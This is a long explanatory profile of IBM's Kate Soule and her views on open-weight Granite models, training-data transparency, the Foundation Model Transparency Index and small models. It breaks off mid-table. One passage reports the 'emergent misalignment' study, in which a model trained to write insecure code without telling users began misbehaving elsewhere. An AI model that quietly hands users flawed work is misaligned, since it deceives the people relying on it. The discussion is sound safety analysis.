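# Kate Soule on open language models, transparency and guardrails at IBM

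## Kate Soule's role at IBM and the Granite models

Kate Soule is director of technical product management for Granite, a family of language models that IBM Research builds and anyone may download. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Since 2024 Soule has argued in podcasts, interviews and press comments that businesses have more reason to trust a language model when its developer publishes it, discloses the data used to train it, keeps it small and runs a separate safety check alongside it. Her job is to get Granite models released and used, so she knows well how IBM makes these choices but also has a reason to defend them.

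### From statistics to Granite

According to *Kate Soule*, a biographical page from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Soule completed a statistics degree at Cornell University and became a senior consultant at Deloitte, where she built AI systems for clients. She then earned an MBA at MIT Sloan, where she researched how to explain AI results to people without technical training.

Soule's early work at IBM was in strategy. An older IBM Research profile describes her as a senior manager responsible for the business strategy for exploratory AI research, including the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint venture of IBM and MIT. Her team ran the programme through which outside companies co-invest in the lab's research. The profile also lists a 2023 conference paper on routing, which means choosing which of several language models should handle a request. Sending easy work to small models later became one of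 her regular themes.

In 2024 Soule's title was program director. By 10 March 2025 she had her present title, which the analyst Maribel Lopez used in Lopez Research's *IBM Granite Models with Kate Soule* (2025). The MIT-IBM lab's biography still listed that title in May 2026, the latest date for which there is firm evidence.

On the podcast Practical AI, Soule called herself an "odd duck" at the lab because she has no PhD or research background. She came from business, though she worked as a data scientist for most of her consulting years. Her authority is therefore strongest on product questions, such as which sizes of model to train, under what licence and for which customers. On the science, she mostly relays her colleagues' work. According to an IBM job advert, her team manages the plan for future Granite models, coordinates researchers and engineers, and releases the results to open-source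 developers, IBM's own software teams and IBM Consulting.

### How a language model is built

A model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training. Soule illustrated this on Practical AI with the line y = mx + b, drawn through a scatter of points. The slope m is a parameter, and a language model has billions of them.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training software then checks which token came next and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t, over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

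IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes IBM's current post-training recipe. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers. Several rounds of reinforcement learning follow, in which the model tries tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a high score. Some scores come from a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics, and others from a second model trained to judge quality. IBM put its two larger 4.2 models through a further round on software engineering, terminal commands and search. It also used human feedback to make the models behave more as people want. Soule often calls post-training "alignment", a word that AI safety researchers use more broadly.

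The cost of inference, which is running a finished model to get an answer, explains much of what IBM does. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, for N parameters and D tokens of data, and inference takes about 2 × N operations per token. The developer pays for training once, while users pay for inference with every request. Soule told Practical AI that developers used to favour many parameters and little data to save on training, but within two years had switched to few parameters and a lot of data to save on inference.

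Developers can adjust how much computation a model uses to answer in two ways. A mixture-of-experts model reduces it by dividing its parameters into groups and using only some of them at each step, so a model with 1 billion parameters may use 400 million at a time. Developers can also increase it by having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Practitioners call this reasoning or thinking, and Soule adopted the term "thinking" but warned that it risks anthropomorphising the software.

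### Open weights, open source and closed access

With closed access, customers send text to the developer's servers, get a reply and usually pay by the token. They never hold the model, and the developer can change or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file of parameters that anyone can download, run on their own machines and train further. A model is fully open source, in the strict sense, if the developer also publishes the training data and code, so that an outsider with enough computing power could rebuild it. These categories are still changing. In November 2026 the panel on *Mixture of Experts*, IBM's weekly AI news podcast, discussed Microsoft's new "licensed weight" models, which fall between open and closed.

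Soule and IBM call Granite open source, but that label guarantees only the weights and a permissive licence, so "open-weight" is the safer description. Going by its score on the academic Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM still discloses far more about its data than most developers.

The licence matters because a downloadable model can still come with restrictions. Google and Meta wrote their own licences for their Gemma and Llama models. Soule told Practical AI that she could see why, since a model is not code and not quite data, but more "a big bag of numbers", and the older licences did not obviously fit. IBM nevertheless chose Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the work as long as they keep the legal notices. Her reason was that a company that customises a model wants no doubt about who owns the result.

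### Granite from 2023 to 2026

IBM introduced Granite in September 2023 with models of 13 billion parameters, which it offered through watsonx, its commercial AI platform. In May 2024 it published the weights of a set of coding models. Soule told Practical AI that the team had at first copied existing designs and tried to innovate on the data instead, with a sourcing process IBM could vouch for.

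IBM released the general-purpose models under Apache 2.0 with Granite 3.0 in October 2024. Fierce Network's *IBM's new generation of models carves a path for open-source AI* gave the two main sizes as 8 billion and 2 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *IBM’s New Granite 3.0 Generative AI Models Are Small* also listed two mixture-of-experts models, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, and two versions of Granite Guardian, a separate model that checks the main one. Soule said that IBM picks its model sizes by asking what hardware a customer already has: a laptop, one graphics processor, or a machine with eight.

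Granite 3.1 followed in December 2024. Granite 3.2, which IBM (2025) announced on 26 February, let users switch step-by-step reasoning on for hard questions and off for easy ones. Soule called the feature experimental at the time and said her team was seriously considering building it into all later models.

Granite 4.0 was a bigger change, combining two designs, the transformer and Mamba. Crouse (2025) reported its release on 2 October in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text, whereas a Mamba layer carries forward a summary of fixed size. IBM says the combination cut memory use by more than 70 per cent for long texts with several simultaneous sessions. The first models ran from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. In RedMonk's *Kate Soule on Granite 4.0 at IBM TechXchange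 2025*, Soule said that the smallest of them outperformed the largest of the previous generation, though this is IBM's own comparison. She also said that the models were certified under ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so the certificate does not show that a given model behaves well.

The 2026 releases reversed some of this. In IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*, published that spring, the chief architect Rameswar Panda said it was a strength that the models performed well "without relying on long chains of thought", since short answers keep costs predictable. Granite 4.2 came out on 25 August, according to IBM Research's news list, with reasoning built in. It has versions with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, again under Apache 2.0. IBM describes the new models as dense, meaning that they use all their parameters at every step, and says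 the advantage is compatibility with customers' systems.

On 1 December 2026 the models in IBM's *Granite 4.2 Language Models* were still the newest language models in its catalogue on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other Granite models had reached version 5.0, including a speech recogniser with only 470 million parameters and a 4-billion-parameter model for reading documents. Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that follows models people can run at home, covered the document model on 2 December in *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル* (2026). It says the compressed version needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary gaming computer can provide. As an exception to the family's usual licensing, IBM bars commercial use of one variant of the speech model, which it trained on restricted data.

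All of these models are small by the standards of the field. The open-weight model that the French company Mistral released in autumn 2026 has a trillion parameters, more than thirty times as many as the largest Granite 4.2 model.

### Why IBM can give the models away

Red Hat, the software company that IBM bought in 2019, gives away the code of its main products and charges businesses for tested versions, support and guarantees. Soule pointed to that business when she was asked on Practical AI why Granite was open. She said any company in this position has to ask why it would give away the result of its spending. The case for openness was easier to make at IBM because managers had already seen open development produce better software.

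The way IBM organises the work also helps. Granite belongs to IBM Research rather than to a single product. Soule said that the group has no profit-and-loss account and that nobody there has to show that the models earn back their cost. IBM publishes no figures for what Granite costs or brings in. The company still uses the models in its products and consulting work, and a customer who begins with a free download may later pay for watsonx, or for Red Hat software to run the model on its own servers. IBM's *Granite* product page promotes version 4.2 for that kind of installation.

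IBM also has less to lose from openness than a company that depends on selling access to one very large model. Soule told RedMonk that IBM expects customers to combine small Granite models with much bigger ones from Mistral, Anthropic and others. If the money is in assembling and running the whole system, a free component makes the rest easier to sell. Mihai Criveti, a panellist on IBM's podcast, made a similar argument about the chipmaker NVIDIA in November 2026, asking why a company that sells the oven wouldn't give away the recipe.

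### The record of her views, and her interest

Much of what Soule has said in public comes from *Mixture of Experts*, a programme IBM launched in May 2024 and named after the model design. Panellists, most of them IBM staff, discuss the week's news. IBM attaches a notice to episodes such as *Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 vibe check and Google’s data center investments* that the opinions are the participants' own and do not necessarily reflect the company's. Her remarks on the show are therefore not evidence of IBM policy, though they are hardly independent either, since IBM produces it.

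The outside interviews vary in their independence from IBM. Practical AI is a general podcast with a host from another company. RedMonk is an analyst firm, but IBM sponsored its video, and the interview took place at IBM's conference. The interviewer, Stephen O'Grady, asked clear questions and did not challenge the answers. Some of what looks like press coverage comes from IBM itself. *Granite 4 bets big on small models* quotes Soule in the style of a news story, but the quotes come from an interview with IBM's own publication.

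Soule has appeared on the podcast less often lately. She was on none of the nine new episodes IBM released between 10 April and 5 June 2026, one of which covered Granite 4.1, and none of the five released from 30 October to 27 November. An episode with her that one podcast directory dates to April 2026 is from a year earlier, judging by its topics, which include the release of Meta's Llama 4. Most of her recorded opinions therefore date from 2024 and 2025, and some concern rival models that their makers have since replaced.

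Soule works for the company that makes Granite, and her success in the job depends on people choosing it. She co-wrote IBM's launch post for Granite 4.0. She and a product marketing manager also signed an IBM post publicising a Gartner report that called IBM "the company to beat" in models for specialised fields. Each of the policies she recommends as good for trust is also a selling point for Granite. But she sometimes gives competitors credit. On Practical AI, she praised Anthropic's Claude 3.7 for letting users vary the amount of reasoning, and she told RedMonk that the big closed labs were doing "really amazing and exciting things".

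## Her case for releasing model weights openly

The reasons Soule gives for open weights in interviews and other appearances mostly concern software quality and commercial freedom, including who should own what customers make with the models. She told Practical AI in March 2025 that IBM had released Granite openly because it considered open source "a far more responsible environment" for developing AI, but she did not explain in that interview what made it more responsible.

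### More testers, and customers who own their work

Anyone can try an open model. A developer can run a small one on a laptop without paying per token and, as Soule told RedMonk, "kick the tires". She also said that open development attracts a diversity of thought that a company does not get by building in private.

Soule's best example of the benefits of openness is IBM's own Granite Guardian, a separate checking model of the kind developers call guardrail models. She told Practical AI that IBM's researchers had seen other people's versions in the open and built on the idea. Armand Ruiz, an IBM vice president, gave another example in May 2024. He said that within days of Meta's release of Llama 3, outsiders had published a version that could handle longer texts.

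The comparison with open-source software has limits, though, because publishing a model's weights makes faults much easier to find but helps less with fixing them. A programmer can usually trace a bug in ordinary code to particular lines and correct them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers working together, so a tester can show that an answer is wrong without knowing which numbers to change. The usual fix is more training. Red Hat, which recommends open models such as Granite, acknowledges that they differ significantly from open code.

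The most practical part of Soule's case is the licence, Apache 2.0, which lets customers own what they build on Granite. She thinks most of the value of generative AI lies in this sort of customisation. She acknowledged on Practical AI that a developer might use a licence to address risks that ordinary software and data do not pose, but IBM decided against this because it wanted the widest possible use. The licence therefore does not prohibit harmful uses, although a ban would have stopped only people willing to obey it.

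### Who pays for the next model

Soule disagreed with some investors who were arguing online in May 2024 that there was a limit to how far open AI could go. They said pretraining was becoming so expensive that companies would soon refuse to give away the result. "I don't buy that argument," she told Tim Hwang, then the host of *Mixture of Experts*, in an episode transcribed in Learning Library's *Voice Rights, Transparency Index, Watsonx*.

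She saw diminishing returns from ever larger models, since much smaller ones could already do a lot of what companies wanted. She also pointed out that pretraining occupies thousands of processors for months, while post-training costs far less. She thought the open-source community was leading innovation in post-training. Outsiders could take a base model such as Llama, which Meta had already paid to pretrain, and keep improving it.

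That explains how people can do a lot with an open model, but somebody still has to pay for the next one. Soule conceded this when Hwang asked why the industry should keep scaling at all. She said the "hidden curse" was that you need big models to make good small ones, and the market had yet to work out what that meant for the companies that build them. Marina Danilevsky, an IBM research scientist on the same panel, expected the industry's attention to return to scale eventually.

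### InstructLab

IBM and Red Hat had just launched InstructLab, a project that would test how much outsiders could contribute. Red Hat (2024) introduced it that May as a way for a community to add improvements to regular new builds of one model. Without something like it, people who want to improve an open model have to make their own copy and retrain it, which is slow and expensive. Ruiz said Soule had driven much of the project on the research side.

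InstructLab uses a method that its developers described in *LAB* (2024), short for Large-scale Alignment for chatBots. It works roughly like this:

1. A contributor picks a place for a new skill or piece of knowledge in a taxonomy, which is a branching list of everything the model should learn, and writes a few example questions and answers. An insurer might write some about the terms of its policies.
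2. A larger "teacher" model generates many more examples of the same kind. Working through the taxonomy branch by branch keeps the material varied.
3. A quality check removes poor examples.
4. The developers train the smaller model on what is left, in stages, with knowledge before skills. They repeat some earlier material along the way, because a model that learns something new can otherwise lose what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

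The developers avoided using closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 as teachers and kept human editing to a minimum. They reported that, on several benchmarks, the resulting models were competitive with models trained on human-written examples or on GPT-4's output. This is good evidence for the method but little evidence about the community, because the paper appeared in March 2024, two months before Red Hat's announcement.

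The InstructLab team has since moved data generation and training into separate projects, SDG Hub and Training Hub, which it expected to be easier to maintain and quicker to improve on their own. It still invites contributions to both. However, they are toolkits that a company can use on its own model, whereas the original idea was for many people to improve one model together.

Soule had also become less confident about fine-tuning, which InstructLab relies on. In IBM's February 2025 episode *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BeeAI agents, Granite 3.2 and emergent misalignment*, she said that fine-tuning made models more brittle and had a limited useful life. Developers were turning to reinforcement learning, which she thought would make it harder for others to fine-tune the finished model. She expected better customisation methods to replace fine-tuning, such as designs that reserve space for added parameters.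 If she is right, outsiders will need different tools to make the cheap improvements she described in 2024.

### DeepSeek-R1 and distillation

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and use commercially. DeepSeek said R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on some math and coding tests, and news reports put its training cost at about $5.6 million. Hwang opened IBM's *DeepSeek facts vs. hype, model distillation and open-source competition* by asking the panel to rate how big a deal R1 was from 0 to 10. Soule gave it a 5, the lowest score on the panel.

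Soule did not dispute the figure, which DeepSeek had published the month before with many caveats. But it covered only a single training run of V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. She said that treating it as the cost of developing the model was like assuming that a marathon runner only ever runs 26 miles. As McConnon reported in *DeepSeek's reasoning AI shows power of small models, efficiently trained*, Soule said the figure left out the computing needed for reinforcement learning, for experiments on which data to include, and for finding the best training settings. She thought the true cost was probably orders of magnitude higher, so start-ups would not suddenly begin pretraining rival models.

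Soule was more interested in what other people could now do with R1. In distillation, a developer collects a large model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model on them. She said people had been doing this with OpenAI's models for years, and Hugging Face was full of datasets of GPT output, probably taken without permission. DeepSeek's licence allowed distillation, so anyone could now legally train a smaller model on a very capable model's answers, "basically for free" compared with the cost of pretraining.

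DeepSeek's own experiments fit Soule's earlier point that small models need big ones. She said the company first tried reinforcement learning alone on Qwen 32B, a much smaller open model, and got little reasoning out of it. Training small models on R1's answers worked far better. However, Soule noted that the distilled versions of Qwen and Llama scored well below the originals on a public leaderboard that mostly tested other abilities. She thought this was acceptable for a company that needs a model for one kind of job.

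She concluded that the main reason to build a very large model is to produce small ones from it. Meta, NVIDIA and DeepSeek had each released a model with more than 300 billion parameters, so large models for training smaller ones were becoming a commodity. She asked why anyone would pay for a closed model with similar abilities.

### The gap between open and closed models

The answer depends on whether open teacher models keep up. In the same IBM episode, Soule said that labs pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) must keep training the largest models they can and have an incentive to keep them "behind closed doors". DeepSeek does not fit this view well. Two months later, in IBM's *DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemini Canvas and GPT-4o image generation*, she described DeepSeek as pursuing AGI just as OpenAI was, yet it had just released another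 large open model.

Companies have so far kept releasing open models, although some investors predicted they would stop. In autumn 2026 the French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter model and NVIDIA expanded its range of open models. On 6 November the panel on IBM's podcast discussed whether developers would still need proprietary AI now that open models were approaching the frontier.

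The strongest models are still closed, though. The best open-weight models are some months behind them, and the leading labs have better models they have not released. Soule's prediction of diminishing returns looks weaker than her prediction about open releases. A week after the discussion of Mistral, the podcast's panel debated whether Claude Fable 5.2, a new closed model from Anthropic, counted as AGI.

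How much a lag of some months matters depends on the work. When Hwang asked in March 2025 whether the top model of 2026 would be open, Soule rejected the question, saying that no model was best at everything and that a company should choose whichever did best on its own task for the money. A firm summarising contracts may never notice the lag, but one that needs the most difficult software written probably will.

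Open weights are also less useful when a model is very large. Soule called DeepSeek's model "kind of a bear" because a user has to load more than 670 billion parameters into memory, and she expected most people to use models of that size through a hosting company. People can try Granite on a laptop because of its size as well as its licence.

### Misuse

A company that sells access to a closed model can look for dangerous requests, cut off a customer and change the model when it discovers a problem. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do any of these things. It also cannot recall the copies if it has misjudged the danger, and a determined user can remove the safeguards built into the model.

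This matters more as models become more capable. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites the International AI Safety Report, a UK-led assessment of the evidence on AI risks. The report warns that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks or biological experiments. The small gap between open and closed models supports Soule's argument, but it also makes this worry more pressing. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, an open one may have it within months, leaving governments and companies little time to prepare.

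Most critics accept that openness has benefits. IAPS's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* introduces a paper led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which weighed the growing potential for misuse against outside oversight, faster progress and less concentrated control. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, made a similar comparison. The benefits it listed included being able to use an open model without sharing data with anyone, and the risks included harm to national security, safety and privacy.

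In *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommends a tiered system in which developers may release more capable models openly once they have shown that it is safe, and restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse. The think tank also wants governments to invest in their ability to detect and respond to misuse, since without that even well-intentioned openness can make people less safe.

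Soule's argument answers some of the critics' concerns. She has good reasons for thinking that open models spread expertise and give customers more control. The danger from Granite itself is probably modest, because its models are small and anyone with bad intentions can already download stronger ones. A tiered system might well leave IBM's releases unrestricted. But her case also relies on other companies continuing to release very large models that can be used to train smaller ones, and those releases worry the critics most.

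In these interviews and episodes, Soule does not discuss catastrophic misuse or the loss of human control over AI, though she may have done so elsewhere. She came closest in the February 2025 episode, when the panel discussed a study of "emergent misalignment". Researchers had trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began to behave badly on unrelated matters too. Soule was not surprised. She said that any fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, and she recommended several layers of checks, as in cybersecurity, including a separate guardrail model. This helps a company that wants its system to behave well, but someone who downloads a model to do harm can leave the guardrail out.

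### IBM's advocacy and the AI Alliance

IBM also lobbies governments on open weights, and its position could easily be confused with Soule's. She was a panellist on IBM's *AI Action Plan, ChatGPT agents and DeepMind at IMO* in July 2025, the week the White House published its plan for AI. Hwang interviewed Ryan Hagemann, IBM's global AI policy issue lead, in a separate segment after her panel.

Hagemann welcomed the plan's support for open-source and open-weight models, which he said IBM had been requesting from the administration and Congress. IBM wants policymakers to stay "hands-off" towards open development. He described the previous administration as neutral and praised a Commerce Department report, apparently the NTIA's, for at least not concluding that open source was bad. Hwang mentioned the earlier debate about whether powerful models were safe to release, and was glad that the government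 now supported openness. Hagemann agreed, but neither said what had made such releases safer. Hagemann also hoped that IBM would benefit from the plan's proposal to export American AI technology as a package.

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, brings together companies, universities and other bodies that favour open development. *Introducing the AI Alliance* (2024), its session description for All Things Open, claims that AI can serve the common good only if safe and responsible AI is rooted in open innovation. This is a broader claim than Soule usually makes. Advocacy is one of the Alliance's six areas of work. IBM remains closely involved, and the Alliance's *Leadership* page lists Anthony Annunziata, who works on open-source AI for both organisations. Soule shares the Alliance's enthusiasm for open development, but she does not speak on its behalf in any of these appearances.

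## Her case for disclosing training data

Soule wants developers to disclose their training data because every customer who builds on a model inherits it. She made the argument on *Mixture of Experts* on 24 May 2024, in the episode that Learning Library transcribed. Ruiz had just said that companies need a base model they can trust because they mix it with their own data. Soule added that it all "goes into a blender", so a customer cannot tell whether an answer came from its own data or from pretraining, and may be taking on a history it knows nothing about.

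The way training works supports her case. Pretraining adjusts all of a model's parameters together, so no particular group of them holds a given document, and fine-tuning then changes those parameters again. Many companies instead leave the parameters unchanged and use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in the company's files and adds them to the prompt. The software can list the passages it supplied, but pretraining still shapes how the model uses them and fills in what they leave out.

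Tracing an answer to training data is sometimes possible. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models, has a tool that finds passages in that data matching an answer word for word. A match does not prove that the passage caused the answer, but it gives the customer a place to start investigating. Outsiders cannot run that search on data a developer keeps private, which is another reason to disclose it.

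### Copyright, bias and liability

A model can reproduce protected text that the customer never gave it. Lawsuits over training data can be costly, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that such lawsuits discourage developers from being open about their data. Soule is therefore asking companies to publish information that could help people sue them.

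Bias is harder to spot, because a model fine-tuned on carefully chosen job applications might still have prejudices from the web pages used in its original training. Disclosing that data can show a customer where to test, though it does not remove the prejudices. IBM estimates that 80 per cent of the non-code documents used to train Granite were in English and 0.19 per cent in Arabic, so a bank in Cairo has good reason to test the model thoroughly before relying on it.

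IBM offers an uncapped indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's costs if someone brings an intellectual-property claim over the customer's use of Granite. It applies only to customers who use Granite through watsonx. IBM confirmed in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a set of answers it wrote for the researchers, that open-source use does not qualify, so companies that download the free weights get IBM's disclosures but not the indemnity.

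IBM's uncapped indemnity suggests that it considers its training data fairly safe. But Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also indemnify paying customers while disclosing much less, so a customer can get this protection without knowing what data went into the model. Indemnity also doesn't address bias.

### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main outside measure of how much developers disclose. A team from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and other universities scores each company's flagship model on 100 indicators, in three groups:

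- **Upstream** indicators cover what went into the model, including data, labour and computing power.
- **Model** indicators cover its design, abilities, risks and safety tests.
- **Downstream** indicators cover distribution, rules for users and effects on society.

A company scores one point or zero on each indicator, and all indicators count equally. In the 2025 edition, a company could earn the same one point for publishing an organisation chart as for naming its largest sources of web data.

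For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. Since 2024 they have asked companies to submit reports, which can include previously unpublished facts. Two researchers score every answer separately and settle any disagreements. The company can then contest the result or disclose more, and in 2025 this stage raised scores by almost 10 points on average. The scorers judge whether an answer is specific enough to earn the point, but they do not inspect the training data to check whether the answer is true.

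### IBM's scores in 2024 and 2025

Soule said on the podcast that Granite had come fourth overall. That fits *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), which put IBM directly after the three top scorers among 14 developers. IBM scored 64, and the average was 58. She recalled the first edition as covering "the top eight or so" developers, but it covered ten, eight of which returned for the second.

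She also said IBM was among the best on data. Its upstream score comes to 22 out of 32, against an average of about 15. The top entry, from the BigCode project with Hugging Face and ServiceNow, earned all 32. IBM counted as a closed developer because the Granite model it submitted that year was available only through its own service.

In the 2025 edition, published that December, IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer came second with 72, and the 13 companies averaged 41. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, 28 of 30 for the model and 33 of 36 downstream. Wan and colleagues found that it was the only company to name its sources of licensed data or to release code for training the model.

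These totals are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the researchers had rewritten most of the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies approached sent in reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. The team compiled reports on six others, which scored about half as much on average. Some of IBM's lead therefore reflects its willingness to submit a report. Soule is one of four IBM employees whom the researchers thank for engaging with them. They also disclose that CRFM and its parent institute have a partnership with IBM, which they say did not affect the scoring.

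Some of the industry's retreat was real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but then stopped. Meta, which published no technical report for Llama 4, saw its score fall from 60 to 31. In 2024 Soule had expected companies to become more open, because she thought there was "safety in numbers" and each company's disclosures would give others the confidence to follow. Danilevsky, on the same panel, expected companies to withhold anything that might cause them legal trouble, and the 2025 results fit her forecast better.

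### What IBM discloses about Granite

IBM's answers for the 2025 index give an unusually full account of how it builds a model. They cover Granite 3 and the early 4.0 models, so some may not apply to Granite 4.2. For example, IBM reported acquiring no new human-generated data, but it used human feedback to train the 4.2 models.

The largest public sources were FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, which are filtered collections of web pages, followed by pages IBM crawled itself and two collections of computer code. IBM licensed more data from OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale. To teach skills such as reasoning and using software tools, it generated synthetic examples with two Mixtral models from Mistral, one of Microsoft's Phi models and two of its own coding models. It does not train on what customers type into watsonx. IBM pretrained the models on 12 trillion tokens, compared with the 2.5 trillion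 it reported for an earlier Granite model in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024).

IBM processed the data in eight steps:

| Step | What IBM does |
|---|---|
| Code licences | Removes code without a permissive licence |
| Blocked sites | Removes pages from addresses known for pirated or harmful material |
| Text extraction | Strips out web formatting and PDF headers |
| Language | Keeps text in 12 languages |
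| Duplicates | Removes exact copies, then near-copies |
| Harmful content | Filters out hate, abuse, profanity and malware |
| Quality | Drops pages that are, for example, more than 90 per cent bullet points, and scores text against known good writing |
| Instruction examples | Uses a language model to score difficulty and quality |

To find near-copies, the software treats each document as a set of short fragments. The overlap between documents A and B is J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the share of all their fragments that appear in both. Comparing every pair in full would take far too long, so the software gives each fragment a random-looking number and keeps the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals J. Repeating this with different numberings gives a good estimate of J with little computation.

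These filters do not remove every copyright problem from the data. The licence check applies to code. For web pages, IBM's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners use to turn crawlers away, but an author who never set one up has not given permission.

Readers can check some of IBM's figures against each other. The usual estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, that gives about 5.8 × 10²³, close to the 5.7 × 10²³ that IBM calculated from computing time. IBM's figures for processor use are less consistent. It said it trained the model on 768 processors over 120 days, which would come to 2.2 million processor-hours, but it reported 832,102. The processors may have stood idle or done other work for much of that time, though IBM did not explain the gap.

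IBM does not publish Granite's total cost, but it put the cost of this one model at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. That supports Soule's claim about DeepSeek that the price of a single run leaves out most of the work.

### Could an outsider rebuild it?

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system. The developer must also describe all the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but does not have to release the data itself. The description must list the datasets that are public or available from third parties and say where to get them.

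Granite comes close to meeting the full definition. The weights are public, and IBM's technical paper for Granite 3.0 lists the datasets, with links to the public ones. The index's scorers gave IBM the point for replicable data because of those lists. However, they required nothing for data a company had developed internally, and IBM keeps some of its own curated datasets private. They also accepted training code without requiring it to match what IBM used. IBM may meet the full definition, but its perfect upstream score does not prove it.

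A well-funded outsider could probably build a model much like Granite, since IBM has even published its recipe for filtering web pages. It would not be the same model, partly because some datasets are missing and partly because the percentages IBM gave for languages and subjects describe the documents it collected, before it decided how much of each to use.

Outsiders can search the public collections in IBM's training data for a particular book or name, but they cannot confirm that it is absent from the private ones. Only IBM, its subsidiary Red Hat, and Schellman, the firm that audited IBM for its ISO 42001 certificate, have direct access to all the data. IBM also had not measured how far Granite 3's training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate it. A model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorised answers. IBM promised to publish the overlap for Granite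 4, and none of the 13 companies earned the point for disclosing overlap.

An auditor for the ISO certificate looks at how a company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and keeps records. Schellman, unlike independent researchers, could see the training data, but certification does not require an auditor to decide whether 12 trillion tokens are lawful or fair.

IBM has also signed its model files cryptographically since Granite 4.0. The signature depends on the exact contents of the file, so a user can verify that the file came from IBM and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature does not rule out bias in the model, and it does not carry over to converted versions, such as the compressed ones that the download service Ollama offers by default.

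### From transparency to safety

In 2024, Soule said she liked the index because it only tried to establish whether developers shared what they had built and tested, not to certify a model as safe or unbiased. IBM was less careful than Soule when it publicised its 2025 score under the headline *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, in an IBM Research article, because a company can be completely open about a weak safety test.

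IBM earned every point in the index's section on risk, including one for being the only company whose risk evaluation outsiders could reproduce. Its list of seven risks includes violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information, but has no separate entry for cyberattacks or biological weapons. IBM holds back a model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, a safety test that its own researchers created. IBM gets credit in the index for stating this threshold, whether or not it is high enough. Granite 3.0 scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in the test's seven categories.

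Still, outsiders can argue about that pass mark only because IBM published it. They can run the same test, add the missing risks and ask for a stricter limit. This is the best argument for linking transparency to safety, but it holds only if someone does that work and IBM responds.

Soule also accepted that companies might start "optimizing for a couple of key things" to raise their scores. Her remedy was for researchers to keep revising the criteria as the technology changed, which *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had planned from the start. The 2024 edition kept the original 100 indicators, but the 2025 revision did much of what she wanted. It added questions on synthetic data and on overlap between training and test data, and it stopped giving credit for vague answers, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation".

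The revision made other points easier to get. Companies now receive credit on many indicators for stating that they do not do something or lack the information. At least ten of IBM's 95 points came from such answers, including three for saying it had no data on how customers use Granite and one for saying it had no way to detect text Granite had generated. The researchers also gave companies sample answers for the first time, and Wan and colleagues noted that almost all of IBM's answers mirrored the samples' format. The shared format makes companies easier to compare, and IBM was following instructions. But Hwang had suggested the opposite approach to Soule in 2024, keeping some of the criteria secret so that companies could not tailor their answers to them.

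## Small models and separate safety checks

Soule thinks most business tasks are too easy to justify paying for a very large model. On Practical AI she estimated that a model with 8 billion parameters or fewer could handle about 80 per cent of uses. She based that figure on the 80/20 rule of thumb, not a measurement, and said IBM aims Granite at that 80 per cent. She expected companies to keep using large models for the hardest tasks, but doubted that those tasks held as much business value.

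Small models keep catching up with older large ones. Soule said Granite's 2-billion-parameter model beat Meta's much older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on numerous benchmarks. But companies also ask for harder things as models improve. In *IBM releases Granite 4.2*, the consultancy DataNorth AI reports that the 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.2 scored 47.67 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. DataNorth thought this was enough for limited internal automation, but said Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model about three times the size, was better at coding.

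### What a small model saves

To illustrate Soule's argument with made-up prices, suppose a company has 100 tasks, and a small model costs 1 unit per task while a large one costs 20.

| Approach | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large model for everything | 100 × 20 | 2,000 |
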